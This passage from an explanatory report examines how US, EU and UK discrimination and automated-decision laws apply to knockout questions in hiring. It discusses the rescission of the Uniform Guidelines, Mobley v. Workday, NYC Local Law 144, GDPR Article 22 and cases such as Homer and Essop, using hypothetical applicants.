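The Office of Legal Counsel cites Wards Cove v. Atonio, a 1989 case that favoured employers, for the point about cost. Critics can object on the basis of the 1991 law, in which Congress said it meant to restore the concepts of job-relatedness and business necessity found in Griggs and other decisions before Wards Cove. Congress also told courts to judge alternatives by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before Wards Cove. The Office can answer that the justices were quoting a 1988 opinion, but only four justices had joined the quoted part.

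Teal also weakens the claim that disparate-impact law pushes employers towards quotas, because the Court did not accept Connecticut's adjusted final numbers as a defense. But an employer could still adjust each step. Connecticut had apparently set its pass mark at 65 to reduce the gap between Black and White candidates, which is the kind of decision that worries the Justice Department.

Industrial psychologists have a more practical objection to withdrawing the guidelines. Their US professional society, SIOP (2025), argues in a December 2025 policy brief that without a common framework, "merit" can come to mean whatever an individual manager believes it to be. It adds that well-designed, validated selection procedures can raise productivity by 20% to 50%. SIOP's members earn part of their living from validation work. The figure also describes the benefit of good procedures, not of the guidelines,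 and employers could keep using sound tests if the guidelines were withdrawn. The point about managers is stronger, since the managers studied in *Discretion in Hiring* did worse when they overruled a test.

### Where the Uniform Guidelines stood in early December

The guidelines exist in several agencies' regulations, and each agency has to remove its own copy.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
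| 9 June | The Justice Department publishes its opinion |
| 24 June | A White House office renews approval for the guidelines' record-keeping, to June 2029 |
| July | The EEOC's agenda projects a final rescission in November, effective in January 2027 |
| 31 July | The federal personnel office's rule dropping the guidelines takes effect |
| October | News reports place the EEOC's proposed rescission at the White House for review |
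| Early December | No completed rescission reported |

DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that the June renewal was an extension without change. The EEOC plans to end the record-keeping duty too, but through a separate proposal that requires public comment. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the agency as close to withdrawing the guidelines themselves. The Labor Department's office for federal contractors has proposed to rescind its own copy of the guidelines, according to Littler.

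The government's personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its federal hiring rules because of the June opinion. It still requires federal agencies to use job-related procedures based on sound job analysis, which would probably have exposed the problem with the warehouse company's degree question. The change has little practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

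None of these documents binds a court. The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies, though judges may find it persuasive. The guidelines were only the agencies' interpretation of Title VII, although courts often relied on them. Title VII and the Supreme Court's decisions bind lower courts, and a rejected applicant can sue under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC, even if the agency declines to pursue the case.

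The rescission could hurt employers as well as help them. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, explains that the guidelines gave companies an officially accepted way to prove that a requirement was job-related. Without them, a company would face the same lawsuit but be less sure how to defend itself. The firm advises employers to keep their validation records, since a court may still apply the old standards.

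The EEOC has also withdrawn guidance that cautioned employers against considering arrest and conviction records, a common subject of knockout questions. Its commissioners voted 2–1 to rescind the guidance on 28 October, according to Colvin (2026) in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The vote did not change Title VII or the state and city laws that restrict such questions.

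### Age limits and experience limits

The clearest case about an automatic rejection rule, EEOC v. iTutorGroup, did not involve artificial intelligence. The EEOC alleged that a company hiring online English tutors asked applicants for their date of birth and programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. One of them applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview.

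The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023, so no court ruled on the facts. A rule that mentions age treats older people differently on its face, so the EEOC did not need an impact ratio or an argument about validity.

Most screens disadvantage older people less openly, and federal law gives applicants less help in those cases. Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied for a post that required at least three and no more than seven years' experience. The employer hired a 29-year-old. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that outside applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the appeals court in Atlanta had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Federal courts elsewhere can decide differently.

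A minimum number of years of experience mostly excludes younger candidates, and the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only people aged 40 and over. A 28-year-old who has run a crew for three years therefore has no federal age discrimination claim against a five-year minimum.

### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley v. Workday could settle whether companies that sell screening software share liability for its results. Derek Mobley is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says employers using Workday's system rejected all of his more than 100 applications, including one in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

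In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let the main claims in Mobley's lawsuit against Workday proceed on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by handing it part of their hiring. Lin reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, did more than apply employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. In 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to receive notice of the age claim and join it.

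The case against Workday concerns features that match and rank applicants, for example by comparing the skills in an application with those in the job advert. A vendor that only stores an employer's six questions and applies the employer's six rules is much closer to the rote work that Lin contrasted with Workday's alleged role. That vendor could argue more strongly that it is not the employer's agent, but the employer would still be responsible for the questions.

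The court ruled again in June 2026, and Workday filed further documents on 10 November. The next hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the features put older applicants at a disadvantage or whether Workday broke the law.

### Disability law and the gap question

The Americans with Disabilities Act protects applicants against screening criteria more directly than Title VII does. It forbids criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, a person or group of people with disabilities, unless the employer shows that the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because this rule protects individuals as well as groups, an applicant doesn't need to show that a question lowers a group's selection rate.

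In 2022, the EEOC gave the example of an automated chat program that rejected everyone who mentioned a significant gap in employment. If an applicant had stopped working for medical treatment, the program might screen that person out because of a disability. The agency took the guidance off its website in January 2025, but the Americans with Disabilities Act did not change.

The same applies to the warehouse company's question about gaps. If a candidate with the carer's skills had spent the same three years recovering from cancer, the company would have to justify the question, and nothing in its job analysis would support it. Because the carer spent those years looking after a parent, this part of the Act offers no protection.

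Employers must also make reasonable accommodations. Someone whose medication rules out night work could ask to swap shifts. Whether the company must agree depends on whether nights are essential to the job and what the change would cost. If an application form rejects the person immediately, they have no chance to ask. The company could list a contact for accommodation requests above the first question.

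Before making a job offer, an employer generally may not ask whether an applicant has a disability, though it may ask whether the applicant can perform the job's tasks.

A separate federal law, the Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act of 1994, forbids employers from refusing to hire someone because of military service. The certificate question doesn't mention service and also rejects civilians who lack the certificate. The sergeant would have to show that military service was a motive for the rejection, which would be difficult if the company had copied the question from an old advert.

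### Laws written for automated hiring

Several U.S. states and cities, the European Union, and the United Kingdom have laws on automated decisions. These laws differ on whether a decision counts as automated when software applies a rule written by a person.

| Law | Is a plain yes/no rule covered? | Help for non-standard experience |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No, if people chose the questions and their weights | None, but another city law covers carers, service members and people out of work |
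| Illinois's 2024 amendment on AI | Probably not | Indirect, through military status and family responsibilities |
| California's 2025 civil rights rules | Probably | Indirect, through veteran or military status |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed | Probably not | Indirect, through veteran status and limited English |
| EU AI Act | No | None by name |
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | Yes, if software alone decides | A chance to put the case to a person |
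| UK data protection law | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved | The same |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Yes | Indirect, through age, sex, race, disability and other protected characteristics |

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to have certain hiring tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Under the city's rules, the law covers only tools for which a computer helps choose the inputs and how much each one counts. The warehouse company chose its own six questions, so the law doesn't cover its form. The law would probably cover a model that learned from past hires which answers matter, if employers relied heavily enough on its output.

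The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. That figure could still help someone suing under another law. Auditors don't have to examine age, disability or how an applicant got into the line of work.

Compliance appears to be low. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how the tool works. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance,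 while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The carer might do better under the city's older human rights law. It protects caregivers, and it bars employers from rejecting people for being out of work unless the employer has a substantial job-related reason. Employers may still require a minimum level of education or experience, so the law gives the sergeant little help with the degree question.

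**Illinois.** From 1 January 2026, employers in Illinois must tell people when they use artificial intelligence in hiring. They may not use it if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and they may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for one. The law defines artificial intelligence as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. A fixed rule that turns "No" into a rejection doesn't infer anything, so it probably isn't covered, but the state's general discrimination law still applies to it. That law protects military status and, since 2025, family responsibilities, so the sergeant and the carer can at least base a claim on a protected category.

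California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Screening CVs for particular terms is one of their examples, and a knockout question that automatically rejects applicants appears to fit the definition. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. If someone sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested the system for bias and what it did about the results.

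The regulations also cover online forms that screen applicants by the hours they can work, because such forms can exclude people because of their religion, disability or medical condition. The employer has to show that the schedule is a job-related necessity and give applicants a way to request an accommodation. The warehouse company could probably keep its night-shift question in California, but it would have to add a way to request an accommodation to the form.

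From 1 January 2027, larger businesses must follow rules from California's privacy agency when they use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about hiring. They must notify applicants before using the technology, give them access to information about how it reached a decision and, in some cases, let them opt out. The rules aren't limited to machine learning, so they could apply to an employer that uses knockout questions to reject people without anyone reading their applications.

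**Colorado.** Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would require employers to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems, assess those systems every year, and offer rejected applicants an explanation and an appeal. Its definition of artificial intelligence also depends on inference. The act lists veteran status and limited proficiency in English among the grounds of discrimination, which would help the sergeant and some immigrants. Legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 and kept debating the act's content, so employers there need to check the version in force.

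### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The software's makers must manage risks, test for accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027.

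A plain yes/no screen is not artificial intelligence under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its output. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. The company would take on all of these duties if it replaced its form with a language model that read CVs, but none of them if it kept the form, even if the form rejected more of the capable candidates than the model did.

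Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, applies whether the software learned its rule or an employer typed it in. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's introductory text mentions online recruitment without human involvement as an example.

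The right has exceptions. An employer may automate a decision if this is necessary to enter into a contract, if a law allows it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. European regulators have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to remove the irrelevant ones. A warehouse with 100 applicants would have a much harder time making that argument.

Even when an exception for contracts or consent applies, the applicant can explain their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in. If the immigrant had applied to a warehouse in Rotterdam, they could have used these rights to explain their foreign degree. But they would have needed to know that software made the decision, and the employer still wouldn't have had to accept the degree.

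Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply to an employer's hiring decisions even if a person gives final approval. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. A hiring tool's score could likewise count as an automated decision if a recruiter always rejects applicants who score below a certain level.

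The UK has loosened its version of this rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, employers may generally make fully automated decisions as long as they tell people about them and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A decision counts as fully automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it, so instantly rejecting a candidate for answering "No" would normally count.

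UK discrimination law uses steps of proof much like those in the US and covers any "provision, criterion or practice", including a single question on a form. If the question puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the question is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. In Essop v Home Office (2017), older candidates and candidates from ethnic minorities had lower pass rates on a promotion test, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the candidates didn't have to explain the difference to bring a claim.

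An earlier UK case closely resembles the sergeant's. Terence Homer, a former police officer, advised police forces on criminal law. His employer had hired him without a law degree because it accepted experience instead, but later required a degree for the top pay grade. By then Homer was in his early sixties and would have reached retirement age before finishing a part-time course. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court held that the rule put people of his age at a particular disadvantage and sent the case back to a tribunal to decide whether the employer could justify the rule. Homer's claim depended on his age, so a 35-year-old colleague with the same experience and no degree would have had no claim, because he could have taken the course.
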